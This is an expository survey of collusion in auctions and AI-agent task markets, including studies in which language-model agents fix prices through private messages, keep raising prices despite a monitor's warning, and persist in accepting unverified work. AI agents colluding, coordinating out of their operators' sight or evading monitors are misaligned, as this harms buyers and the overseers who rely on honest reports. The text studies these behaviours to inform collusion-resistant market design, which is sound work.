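*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (Dianat and Freer, 2023) repeats the case of a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer the full amount of his mailed bids, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

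An operator who expects this treatment no longer does best by reporting honestly. If the platform always pays the winner barely more than its own report, the second-price auction becomes a first-price auction in practice. With three agents whose costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, A's operator would then do best to ask for about 53 instead of 30. The operator's best report again depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

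### The trilemma of credible auctions

*Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) defines an auction as credible if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect. It finds that no auction that maximizes the auctioneer's expected revenue can be credible, dominant-strategy truthful and completed in a single round of sealed bids all at once.

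| Auction | Single round | Dominant-strategy truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, sealed bids | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price, sealed bids | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clock | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows its own bid and therefore what the price should be. The clock auction is credible because the auctioneer never learns the lowest fee the winner would have accepted. Suppose the platform acts for a buyer to whom the work is worth 100, the agents' costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the fee falls from 50, the most the buyer should offer. At 45, B drops out, leaving only A. The platform could pretend that B is still there and keep lowering the fee, but it knows only that A's cost is below 45. A fee of 40 would therefore have a one in nine chance of being refused, leaving the buyer with nothing. Stopping at 45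 gives the buyer a certain gain of 55, while continuing to 40 gives her 53.3 on average. With sealed reports, the platform would have seen A's cost of 30 and could have lowered the fee to 31 without any risk.

The theorem covers the sale of a single item to bidders whose private values are drawn independently from the same known distribution. It also assumes that only the winner pays and that the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately. The theorem doesn't extend to VCG auctions of several tasks, but a platform running one can invent or hide reports in the same way.

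Dianat and Freer tested the theory with people. In groups of three, one participant was the seller and two were buyers with private values between 0 and 100. In one version of a second-price auction, the seller could choose the winner and charge any price up to the winner's bid. In theory, sellers should charge the full bid and buyers should bid half their value, as in a first-price auction. Sellers often overcharged, but usually by less than they could have. Buyers bid about 83% of their value on average, compared with 74% in a first-price auction and 101% in a second-price auction that the seller couldn't manipulate.

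Dianat and Freer attribute this restraint to a dislike of breaking rules. When they removed the rules in a further experiment, both sides behaved more as they would in a first-price auction. A platform that uses software to maximize its revenue may show less restraint than these sellers did.

Publishing every report would expose some of the manipulation, because B's operator would notice if its report were missing. But it would help a ring check whether its members kept their agreement. A blockchain contract could prove that the platform applied the payment formula correctly to the reports it received. Neither measure would expose a report of 31 from an agent that the platform had registered under another name.

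## How AI agents come to collude

In the earlier one-task example, agents A, B and C have costs of 30, 45 and 60, and B can raise A's payment from 45 to 60 by reporting 60. B's operator may have agreed on that figure with A's operator and written it into B's prompt. Or the two agents may have agreed on it themselves, in messages that neither operator asked for or read. Or, without communicating with A, B may have learned from hundreds of lost tasks that reporting 60 earns it no less than reporting 45.

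The buyer pays 60 in every case, so an investigator can't identify the cause from the reports on a single task. They would need the agents' prompts, messages and history, and could then rerun B in a copy of the market.

| Cause of the false report | Records that would point to it | What a rerun should show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between operators | A prompt that tells B to report 60, or contacts and transfers between the firms | B reports 45 once its prompt gives only its true cost |
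| Agreement between agents | Messages between A and B, or notes about a deal in their memory | B reports 45 if it starts with a blank memory and can't contact A |
| Learning without messages | Reports that rise over many tasks, with no deal in any prompt or message | B reports 45 if it starts learning afresh, but blocking its messages changes nothing |

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weaker evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not match the computation behind its choice (Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). An incriminating prompt isn't conclusive either. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) distinguishes collusion that a prompt asks for from collusion that arises unprompted, and calls attempts that don't take effect "collusion-on-paper".

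### Paying a rival's agent to lose

If agents can pay one another, one operator can produce a collusive price without anyone else's agreement. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) models this in two stages. Each operator first gives its agent a payment policy that sets what it will pay every other agent after each possible combination of bids. The agents then bid in a long series of auctions for identical items, counting these payments as part of their profit. They can use any regret-minimizing learning method.

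Kolumbus and colleagues call an auction stable if no operator can gain by introducing payments when nobody else uses them. They prove that a second-price auction for one item is not stable when the two highest values differ. They also construct a set of policies under which the seller earns revenue only while the agents are still learning. No operator can gain more than a tiny amount by abandoning these policies.

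Suppose an item is worth 1 to the operator of one agent, High, and 0.5 to the operator of another, Low.

1. High's operator tells High to pay Low 0.01 whenever High bids exactly 1 and Low bids zero. If High bids anything other than 1, it has to pay Low a very large sum.
2. The large sum makes 1 the best bid for High whatever Low does. High learns to bid 1 almost every time, so it almost never pays the large sum.
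3. Low can now win only by bidding more than the item is worth to its operator. Any losing bid above zero earns nothing, while a bid of zero earns 0.01, so Low learns to bid zero.
4. High wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is zero. High's operator earns 0.99 per auction and Low's operator earns 0.01.

The large sum keeps High from drifting to lower bids. Once Low bids zero, High can win the item for free with any positive bid. Without the large sum, High would have no reason to prefer a bid of 1 to a bid of 0.1, which Low could learn to beat.

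The payment to Low can be tiny because it only has to break a tie between losing bids. Even without the payment, the price averaged about 0.27 in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations with these values, compared with the honest price of 0.5.

The next table shows how the payment affects one learning method. Low uses the weighting method described earlier, starting with equal weights on eleven bids from 0 to 0.5. After each auction, it multiplies the weight of each bid by e^(0.1 × profit), where profit is what that bid would have earned.

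| Auctions since the payments began | Chance that Low bids zero | Average price | Average profit of High's operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.250 | 0.749 |
| 1,000 | 21% | 0.216 | 0.782 |
| 5,000 | 94% | 0.017 | 0.973 |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 0.0001 | 0.990 |

A payment of 0.001 would have the same effect but take ten times as long. Automated bidders in online advertising may take part in thousands or even millions of auctions an hour, so they can get through ten thousand quickly. A platform for software jobs might take years to offer that many comparable tasks.

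In the task market, A's operator could have A pay B and C 1 each whenever they report 100, the most the buyer will pay. If B and C learn to report 100, A receives 100 and its operator's profit rises from 15 to 68. A ring of operators would probably have to give B and C a larger share, but here 1 each is enough because their agents respond to whatever profit is on offer and don't bargain over the rest.

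This outcome depends on High's operator being the one who commits to the top bid. Low's operator could offer its own payments, but it would have to compensate High for the large sum to make High bid less than 1. Kolumbus and colleagues note that without a limit on payments, every operator would try to commit to the highest bid and pay the others to bid zero, so there would be no equilibrium. The model also keeps the values and payment policies fixed while the agents learn.

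Payments are profitable in first-price auctions too, but they have to be larger. Low can sometimes win by bidding a little above zero, so the payment has to make bidding zero more profitable. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that High's operator does best by offering 0.25, half of Low's value, each time Low bids zero. By their formulas, High's operator then earns about 0.56 per auction instead of 0.50, and Low's operator earns 0.25 instead of nothing. The average price falls from about 0.50 to about 0.10, and Low wins about 18% of the auctions although the item is worth less to its operator. This result covers a narrower class of learning methods, which rarely choose bids that have done badly in the past.

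### Learning without payments or messages

Some learning agents arrive at low prices in auctions without paying or contacting one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders that used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Both valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each bidder kept an estimate of the present and future profit from every possible bid. It usually made the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, and it updated only the estimate for the bid it had made. The bidders did not remember each other's past bids, so they couldn't plan to punish a rival for bidding more.

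Competitive bidders would have bid 0.95 in either type of auction. Across 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, average revenue was 0.95 with second-price payments but only 0.24 with first-price payments.

The difference arises when one bidder experiments. Suppose both are bidding 0.20, and one tries 0.50 and wins. In a first-price auction, it pays its own bid, so it learns to lower its bid to 0.25. In a second-price auction, it pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.50 or 0.25, so it has no reason to lower its bid. When the two bidders next settle on the same bid, that bid tends to be lower in the first-price auction.

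Banchio and Skrzypacz checked this explanation against several others. Second-price bidders that started with bids of 0.40 returned to competitive bids, so their success did not depend on a favourable start. When the researchers added an artificial pull towards lower bids, second-price revenue fell as well.

These results are compatible with the average price of 0.27 that Kolumbus and Nisan found in second-price auctions, because the bidders' values differed in only one of the studies. The Q-learning bidders had equal values, so a bidder that kept losing could always profit by bidding more. In Kolumbus and Nisan's auctions, Low could never win at a profit, so its bids stopped improving. Agents with different costs are in the same situation as these unequal bidders, so the competitive result for Q-learning bidders is weak evidence that a task market would be competitive.

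The finding that first-price auctions are more vulnerable may not generalize either. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) attributes this finding to specific versions of Q-learning with identical bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) adds that the leading bidding systems on major auction platforms instead solve the problem of spreading a fixed budget over many auctions.

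When Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the Q-learning bidders the lowest bid that would have won each first-price auction, the bidders could update their estimates for every bid. They then bid more competitively, and revenue rose close to the competitive level.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows what information bidders would need under VCG to calculate what their other bids would have earned. In its example, a search site sells two advertising slots, which bring 100 and 80 clicks. If the winners bid 6 and 5 per click, a losing bidder who knows these bids can calculate that the better slot would have cost it 520 and the other 400, and so what any bid would have earned. But this information wouldn't help Low, whose learning method already takes those earnings into account.

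### Language models that can talk

Language models can propose a price in words, so they don't need thousands of auctions to learn to coordinate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sellers of identical goods that could message each other and had no instruction to collude. In one simulation, three agents tried out prices before settling into a pattern of leading and following that raised prices. In another, the agents agreed at the outset to fix prices.

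*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared sellers with and without a message channel in a market where buyers and sellers both name prices. Five sellers valued each unit of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price midway between the two. The researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They ran ten sessions with messages and ten without.

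They then tested two kinds of pressure. Under oversight, the sellers learned that a monitor was reading their messages and that they could lose their trading licences for colluding. Under urgency, the chief executive warned each seller in a message that it would be "decommissioned" if it did not keep its margins healthy.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
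| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could message each other asked higher prices, which became increasingly similar, but made fewer sales. Dividing their profit by the average margin gives roughly 43 sales per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The 95% intervals for price and profit overlap, so neither difference is certain. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the models tried to coordinate than that they gained from it.

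Urgency had a much clearer effect on prices, and the warning about licences did almost nothing to counter it. But the executive wrote that management was tracking the average price of each seller's trades. Each seller could have held out for a high price independently, so the rise to $96 doesn't by itself prove an agreement.

The sellers ran on GPT-4.1 and, in some sessions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models date from early 2025 and have since been superseded. These sessions can't show whether a newer model would coordinate more skilfully or be more likely to heed the warning.

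### How easily collusion breaks down

When sellers can't talk, collusion lasts only if each seller resists the temptation to undercut the others. In theory, a seller resists if it cares enough about the future profits it would lose once its rivals responded. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how differences between sellers affect this choice. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and set prices for up to 1,000 periods, with ten runs per condition.

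| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one told to value only current profit | 10% |
| One able to see its rival's past prices, one not | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning agent | 2% or 8% |
| One 32-billion-parameter model, one 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |

The figure was lower when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning than when it was still adapting. The difference in model size slowed collusion but hardly weakened it. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed.

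Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks up as sellers join the market. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measure every market against the competitive price for two sellers, about $1.47. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, so the next table gives the competitive and monopoly prices for each number of sellers, calculated from their demand formula.

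| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap from competition to monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.801 | $1.473 | $1.925 | 73% |
| 3 | $2.000 | $1.370 | $2.000 | 100% |
| 4 | $1.632 | $1.331 | $2.054 | 42% |
| 5 | $1.514 | $1.312 | $2.097 | 26% |

On this measure, three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but even the lowest of their final prices was, on average, a quarter of the way to the monopoly price. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, though by less than the original percentages indicate.

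### What keeps collusion going

Collusion may be hard to stop even when it is hard to start. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then accept or reject the other's finding. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after seeing the other's complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long. But the agents have only two rounds of messages, with a limit of 200 characters, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the other did its task correctly, so accepting usually earns more points than rejecting.

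Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept, and treats collusion as formed after two such episodes. He saved the history of each pair at that moment, then resumed it several times with one thing changed. The experiment used 15 histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
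|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A 10-point penalty for accepting, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent ended the joint behaviour, but the agent that stayed kept accepting unverified work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The new agent always refused it.

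If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded every time, whether or not one agent was experienced.

Erasing part of the agents' memory rarely stopped the collusion. Cahyono separately removed their past messages, private notes and the reasons for earlier verdicts. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing memory, stopping only when GPT-6-Luna lost its past messages. According to Cahyono, earlier research found that collusion between Q-learning agents breaks down with a new rival because each agent has adapted to its original partner. The language models had instead adopted a general belief that a summary was good enough, which they could apply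 with any partner.

This is a mild form of collusion. Agents that obeyed the rule could never accept good work, so relying on a convincing summary was reasonable. When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. He also selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes, and these may collude more persistently than other pairs.

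The results are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, because differences between sellers can prevent collusion from forming and memory can still preserve it once it forms. But the two experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't show whether a price-fixing arrangement would be equally persistent.

### Agents built on the same model

Agents that share a model should find it easier to predict each other, which could help them settle on a price without talking. Cahyono cites research in which models from the same family more often converged on the same choice when they couldn't communicate. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect of this kind in first-price auctions. The parts of the bids that known features of the orders couldn't explain had a correlation of 0.053 when two agents used the same model, and almost none when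 they used different models.

Similar bids can help or hurt the seller, depending on the auction. In a first-price auction, they lower the expected highest bid, which sets the price. With two bidders and second-price payments, the lower bid sets the price, and similar bids raise it on average. The concern under VCG is that agents that would lose anyway may misreport in the winner's favour, and correlated bids are not evidence that they do.

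Lee directly tested how shared models affect prices. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating, using low-cost models from four companies. Lee ran 11 combinations of these models 20 times each, including markets with one model, two models and all four. In markets with a single model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

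Mixing models did not reduce collusion overall. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the same models were in single-model markets. Markets that included Claude were less collusive by the same comparison, because Claude lowered its prices when its rivals did. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee reports a similar result from another study of two-firm markets, in which pairs using the same model did not collude more than mixed pairs.

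Mixed groups were no safer in the other experiments. In the double auctions, seller groups that mixed GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned the highest average profit, although the differences were well within the margin of error. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a new agent running a different model and kept the reward, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. A platform would therefore learn little from counting the models its agents use, and would need to know how those particular models behave together.

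### What carries over to VCG

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether language-model agents collude under second-price or VCG payments. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies repeated auctions between two language-model bidders, but with first-price payments. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) includes second-price auctions, but each is a single auction with a separate prompt for every bidder, so the bidders cannot build up an arrangement.

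The closest case is the 15-round series of second-price auctions that Shah and colleagues ran with GPT-4o bidders. But those bidders could not exchange messages or payments, and the researchers weren't testing whether they would collude.

The pricing experiments are an imperfect guide to collusion under VCG because the incentives differ. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while three rivals charge the monopoly price raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Collusion lasts only if sellers keep forgoing that gain. Under VCG, B loses nothing by reporting 60, so an arrangement between A and B could last longer than the pricing experiments suggest.

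It may also be harder to start. Sellers that all raise their prices share the benefit directly, but only A gains from B's false report, so B needs a payment from A, a favour on another task or an operator that owns both agents. Without one of these, a language model that reports the cost in its prompt would never help A. A learning algorithm like Low can still drift away from its true value by itself, because nothing rewards it for staying there.

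VCG would be a good setting for the missing experiment on persistence. Cahyono tried to study persistence in a pricing market and a double auction, but got no usable result because fresh agents didn't price competitively. Second-price payments provide a clear baseline, the honest report, and at least one model, GPT-5-mini, already bids almost exactly its value.

Researchers could give A, B and C a long series of tasks and record B's reports, first with no contact between the agents, then with messages, and then with payments as well. If B began to report 60, they could replace A with a fresh agent that offered B nothing. If B then went back to reporting 45, the arrangement with A had kept the price up. If it kept reporting 60, it had acquired a habit that it could take to other markets.

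## Payment rules that resist coalitions and what they give up

If B reports 60 instead of 45, for whatever reason, VCG pays A more and B loses nothing. A platform can remove this incentive to collude by making each agent's terms independent of the other agents' reports, but then it can't use those reports to find the cheapest agent. Other payment rules use more of the information in the reports, but they resist only some coalitions or need facts that a platform may not have.

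### Coalitions with and without side payments

A mechanism is group strategyproof if no coalition can make one member better off by misreporting without making another worse off. VCG fails this test, as the pair of A and B shows.

If the platform offers the task at a fixed price to one agent after another, in an order chosen in advance, a coalition can't help one member by lying without hurting another. Suppose the price is 50 and the platform asks B, whose cost is 45, before A, whose cost is 30. B accepts and earns 5. If B declined, A would earn 20, but B would lose its 5. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, prove that the same holds for any coalition. The first member to receive an offer can't benefit from the others' answers, which come later, so it loses by answering falsely.

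Side payments defeat this protection. If A's operator pays B's operator 10 to decline, each ends up with 10, compared with 0 and 5 if both are honest.

Goldberg and Hartline give a more extreme example, in which 100 users can share the $100 cost of a digital product. The mechanism finds the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share. One user values the product at $100, another at $0.99 and the other 98 at $1 each. If all are honest, the first user buys it alone for $100 and gains nothing. If the $0.99 user claims to value it at $1, all 100 users get it for $1 each. That user loses one cent and the first gains $99, so a small side payment from the first user would leave both better off. The mechanism is still group strategyproof because, without a side payment, the $0.99 user loses by lying.

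A platform could make VCG pass the weaker test with a trivial change. Suppose that in 1% of cases it ignores how the reports rank, picks one of the three agents at random and offers it a random price between 0 and 100. If B reported 60, it would sometimes miss a profitable offer and lose about 0.004 on average, but A would still gain almost 15. Goldberg and Hartline analyse a similar auction and doubt that it resists collusion much better than Vickrey's.

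They therefore propose a stricter standard, t-truthfulness, which requires that no coalition of up to t participants can raise its members' total profit by misreporting, even if the members can pay one another.

### Why efficient mechanisms fail

In 1979, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that Groves payments can't meet this stricter standard. As Schummer explains in *Manipulation through Bribes* (2000), they studied a choice between two public outcomes, with no restriction on how much participants might value each. For every coalition size from two to one less than the number of participants, no Groves mechanism resists coalitions of that size. Deckelbaum and Micali (2016), in *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, describe the corresponding limit for auctions of several identical items. If participants report only their own values, no mechanism can be efficient and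 also make honesty a dominant strategy for every coalition.

The single-task example shows why. An efficient mechanism that keeps A and B honest individually has to give each a Groves payment, which includes the reported welfare of everyone else. To keep them honest as a pair, their total payment must also be a Groves payment, as if they were one participant. But the two individual payments together include the total welfare once more than the pair's payment should. The platform can correct this only by adjusting A's payment according to B's report and B's payment according to A's.

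Such adjustments can cancel the excess only if a change in A's cost has the same effect on the highest total welfare whatever B's cost is. When B's cost is 45, raising A's cost from 30 to 50 lowers the highest total welfare by 15, because B takes over the work. When B's cost is 60, the same change lowers it by 20, so no pair of adjustments can match both figures.

Schummer asked whether a designer could avoid the problem by giving up efficiency. He considered only the simplest kind of collusion, in which one participant pays another to misreport and reports truthfully itself. He assumed that money adds separately to everyone's utility, that values vary continuously, and that a continuous path connects any two types. He also assumed either that the number of outcomes is finite or that the types are smoothly connected in Holmström's sense. Under these conditions, if no such bribe is ever profitable,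 one participant's report can't affect another's profit.

For a finite number of outcomes, the proof works like this, with A's operator as the possible briber.

1. Suppose a tiny change in B's reported cost made A's profit jump. If B's true cost were just short of that point, B's operator would lose almost nothing by reporting a cost just beyond it, and A's operator could pay it to do so. A's profit therefore can't jump.
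2. Because there are only finitely many outcomes, a sufficiently small misreport leads to an outcome that B's operator likes exactly as much as the honest one. A must not gain from it, or any bribe at all would be enough.
3. From every starting point, then, small changes in B's report never raise A's profit. A continuous quantity with this property has to be constant.

Schummer also proves that if participants' values can vary widely enough, the mechanism must choose the same outcome and payments whatever they report. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, reaches this conclusion under weaker conditions. The results hold even if most of each bribe is lost in transfer.

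An exception arises when each agent cares only about its own part of the outcome. An agent can then accept or decline its task without affecting anyone else, as with a posted price.

### Why posted prices remain

Goldberg and Hartline prove that posted prices are the only mechanisms that resist coalitions with side payments when each participant's private information is a single number, such as its cost. They assume that participation is voluntary and that participants who get nothing pay nothing. Any mechanism that resists pairs is a posted price, so it also resists coalitions of every other size.

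Their proof compares what one operator loses by misreporting with what its partner gains.

1. An operator's honest report is already its best. If it misreports by a small amount, it loses at most that amount times the change in its chance of winning.
2. If the pair can't profit, the partner's gain can't be larger than this loss.
3. The partner's gain depends on what the first operator reports, whatever its true cost. A large misreport can therefore be split into many small ones, and the partner's gains added up.
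4. Suppose a misreport of 10 changes the first operator's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The partner can gain at most 5 if this is a single step, 0.5 if it is ten steps and 0.05 if it is a hundred. The only gain small enough for any number of steps is zero.
5. The same argument in reverse rules out a loss. Since this is true whatever the partner's own cost, the first operator's report can't affect the partner's price or its chance of winning.

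Suppose the platform offers A one task and B another, each at 50. A makes a profit of 20 and B a profit of 5. Neither agent's answer affects the other's offer, so the pair can't make more than 25 together. Even a coalition of all the agents can't raise the price if the platform is willing to leave tasks undone when they all refuse.

Goldberg and Hartline add that if participants can pass on what they receive, a mechanism that resists collusion must offer everyone the same price. Suppose each agent has time for one task, and the platform offers 25 to A, whose cost is 30, and 55 to C, whose cost is 60. Both should decline because the offers are below their costs. But C could accept and pass the task to A, for a joint profit of 25. With a single price, passing the task to A would be profitable only if A would have accepted the platform's offer anyway. Software agents can subcontract easily,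 so a platform that sets individual prices should expect them to do so.

### One task and several willing agents

Posted prices are harder to protect from collusion when there are more willing agents than tasks. Suppose the platform has one task, offers 50 and chooses at random between A and B, who both accept. A would make a profit of 20 on the task and B would make 5, so their expected joint profit is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. If A's operator pays B's to stay away, A always gets the task and the pair makes 20.

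This doesn't contradict the theorem, because A's chance of getting the task depends on B's answer. It also harms nobody, since the buyer still pays 50 and the cheaper agent does the work. But other agreements harm independent operators. If A and C collude, C can claim to be willing and, if chosen, pass the task to A. Their chance of getting the task rises from one half to two thirds and their combined expected profit from 10 to 13.3, while B's chance falls to one third. Kudva and colleagues prove that colluders facing a posted price may win more items by overbidding in this way. The seller's revenue stays the same, but the independent bidders are worse off.

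The platform could stop both tricks by choosing one agent at random before asking anyone, and leaving the task undone if that agent declines, as long as agents can't transfer the offer. With A, B and C equally likely to be chosen, the expected surplus would be 41.7 out of a possible 70. The loss grows with the number of agents. With ten agents, at least one has no more than a 10% chance of being chosen. If only that agent can do the work at a worthwhile cost, the platform can expect at most a tenth of the possible surplus. Goldberg and Hartline use this kind of argument to prove that posted prices can't guarantee any fixed share of the best possible welfare when supply is limited.

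### Choosing the price

How well a posted price protects the platform depends on how well the platform can choose that price. The table is for a single task worth 100, assigned at random to one of the willing agents.

| Price | Willing agents | Average cost of the work | Total surplus | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | None | – | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | A | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| 50 | A and B | 37.5 | 62.5 | 50 |
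| 80 | A, B and C | 45 | 55 | 20 |

A price of 25 is below every agent's cost, so no agent does the task and the surplus of 70 is lost. At a price of 40, the buyer pays less than the 45 she would pay under VCG with honest reports. But the platform needs some idea of the agents' costs to choose 40 instead of 25. If it tries to learn those costs from answers to earlier offers, operators have a reason to refuse early offers in the hope of better ones.

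Goldberg and Hartline show that if buyers may value a digital product at anything from 1 to 100, a seller who chooses a price in advance expects, in some cases, at most about 22% of what the best single price would have earned.

A platform with many participants can use some of their information if it accepts a small risk of manipulation. Goldberg and Hartline's method counts how many bidders would accept each price, then rounds the count to a grid whose position is random. Suppose 100 bidders would accept a price and each point on the grid is double the one before. Two colluders can shift the count only between 98 and 102, and there is about a 6% chance that a grid point falls in that range. Otherwise, the colluders can't change the rounded count. With five bidders, two colluders could shift the count between 3 and 7, a range wide enough to always contain a grid point. The method therefore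 offers little protection to a platform with only a few suitable agents for each task. It can also be wasteful, since Goldberg and Hartline's proof for a limited number of items guarantees only a thirty-second of the best welfare.

### Payments that no group can undercut

Core-selecting payments are meant to ensure that losing agents can't win a job by colluding. Payments are in the core if no group of agents could offer the buyer a deal that she and they would all prefer.

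In the half-job example, E and F collude by reporting zero, and VCG pays them 60 each. But D would do the whole job for 60, so the buyer and D could both do better without E and F. A core-selecting rule therefore pays the pair at most 60 in total. Their true costs add up to 70, so they lose at least 10.

Karaca and colleagues prove that these rules keep any group that would lose if it were honest from profiting by colluding. The group can't receive more than the buyer saves by using it, and if it would have lost honestly, that saving is less than the work really costs. An operator that uses several names also can't earn more than it would under VCG with one honest report. These guarantees don't depend on how the costs of different tasks combine, unlike the corresponding guarantees for VCG. The United Kingdom and Switzerland have used variants of these rules to sell radio spectrum.

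With this protection, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose E and F can each do half the job for 20, so they should win. VCG would pay them 40 each, but the core allows only 60 in total. Karaca and colleagues propose choosing, among the core payments that are best for the agents, the ones closest to the VCG payments, which here means 30 each. If E reports 38 instead of 20, this rule pays E 39 and F 21. If F also reports 38, their total is 76, and D gets the job. E and F then each lose the profit of 10 they would have made by reporting honestly, and the work costs 60 instead of 40.

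Among core-selecting rules, this one minimizes the most an operator can gain by lying on its own. That maximum is the difference between the operator's VCG and core payments, which is 10 for E. When no group of losers could profit under VCG, the two sets of payments are the same and honesty is again a dominant strategy. The single-task auction is such a case, so core-selecting payments do not stop B from raising A's payment to 60.

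### Asking operators to name their partners

In *Collusive dominant-strategy truthfulness*, Chen and Micali (2012) avoid the limits found by Green, Laffont and Schummer by having each participant report its coalition as well as its value. Their mechanism makes it optimal for every coalition to report both honestly.

*Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (Aryal and Gabrielli, 2015) adapts the rule to buying. The platform first compares the reported coalitions. If one operator names a partner that doesn't name it back, nobody gets the task and the platform imposes fines. If the reports match, the cheapest agent does the work and the platform pays its coalition an amount equal to the lowest cost reported by anyone outside it.

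If A and B report that they are colluding, the platform ignores B's cost when it sets A's payment and pays 60. They would have received the same amount by colluding secretly under VCG, so they have no reason to misreport. The buyer doesn't save money, but she can be sure that the cheapest agent does the work. That matters most when a ring would otherwise withhold an agent or fail to identify its cheapest member.

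According to Deckelbaum and Micali, the original mechanism assumes that the designer can impose high fines and knows the highest value any participant could place on an item. A task platform would similarly need a maximum price, because if A, B and C formed a ring, there would be no outside report to set the ring's payment.

Aryal and Gabrielli estimated the cost of the rule from California highway contracts awarded between 2002 and 2008. Of 413 bidders, 15 failed at least one statistical test of competitive bidding. Treating all 15 as a single ring, they found that the rule would have cost the state about $107 million more, or 5% of its spending. A narrower test left four suspects, which reduced the extra cost to $34 million, or 1.6%. Including the economic cost of raising the money through taxes increased these estimates to 6.5% and 2.08%.

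These figures may be too low for a market where operators know the rule in advance. Aryal and Gabrielli take the existing rings as given. But if A and B are independent, they can raise A's payment from 45 to 60 by forming and declaring a coalition. The rule gives every pair of close competitors a reason to do this. Aryal and Gabrielli also acknowledge that the buyer would have to promise never to use the reports to prosecute the colluders.

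### Using suspicions about who colludes

A platform may be able to guess which operators collude without asking them. Kudva and colleagues designed an auction for identical items that uses a classifier, a program that predicts whether each bidder is a colluder.

The auction calculates one price from the reports of trusted bidders, starting with the weakest reports. A bidder whose report influences the price cannot win at that price. The auction offers the items to trusted bidders first and sells any left over to the suspects at the same price. The suspects' reports affect neither the price nor the number of items left for them. If every bidder is correctly labeled as trusted or suspect, honesty is optimal for each independent bidder and for the ring as a whole.

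In the earlier example with two tasks, a ring had agents with costs of 20 and 35, and two independent agents had costs of 40 and 70. Under VCG, the ring could raise the price to 70 by withholding one agent. In a task version of the new design, the platform could set any price up to the independent report of 70, such as 50. The independent agent with a cost of 40 would accept first, and the ring would get the other task. The buyer would pay 100 instead of 140, but the work would cost 60 instead of the minimum of 55, because the platform gives the independent agent priority over the ring's agent with a cost of 35.

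A colluder that the classifier misses can still influence the price, while an honest bidder that it wrongly flags loses its priority and can't influence the price. Kudva and colleagues conclude from their guarantees that wrongly flagging an honest bidder is the worse mistake, so a platform should flag bidders cautiously. If the platform flags nobody, the auction becomes VCG.

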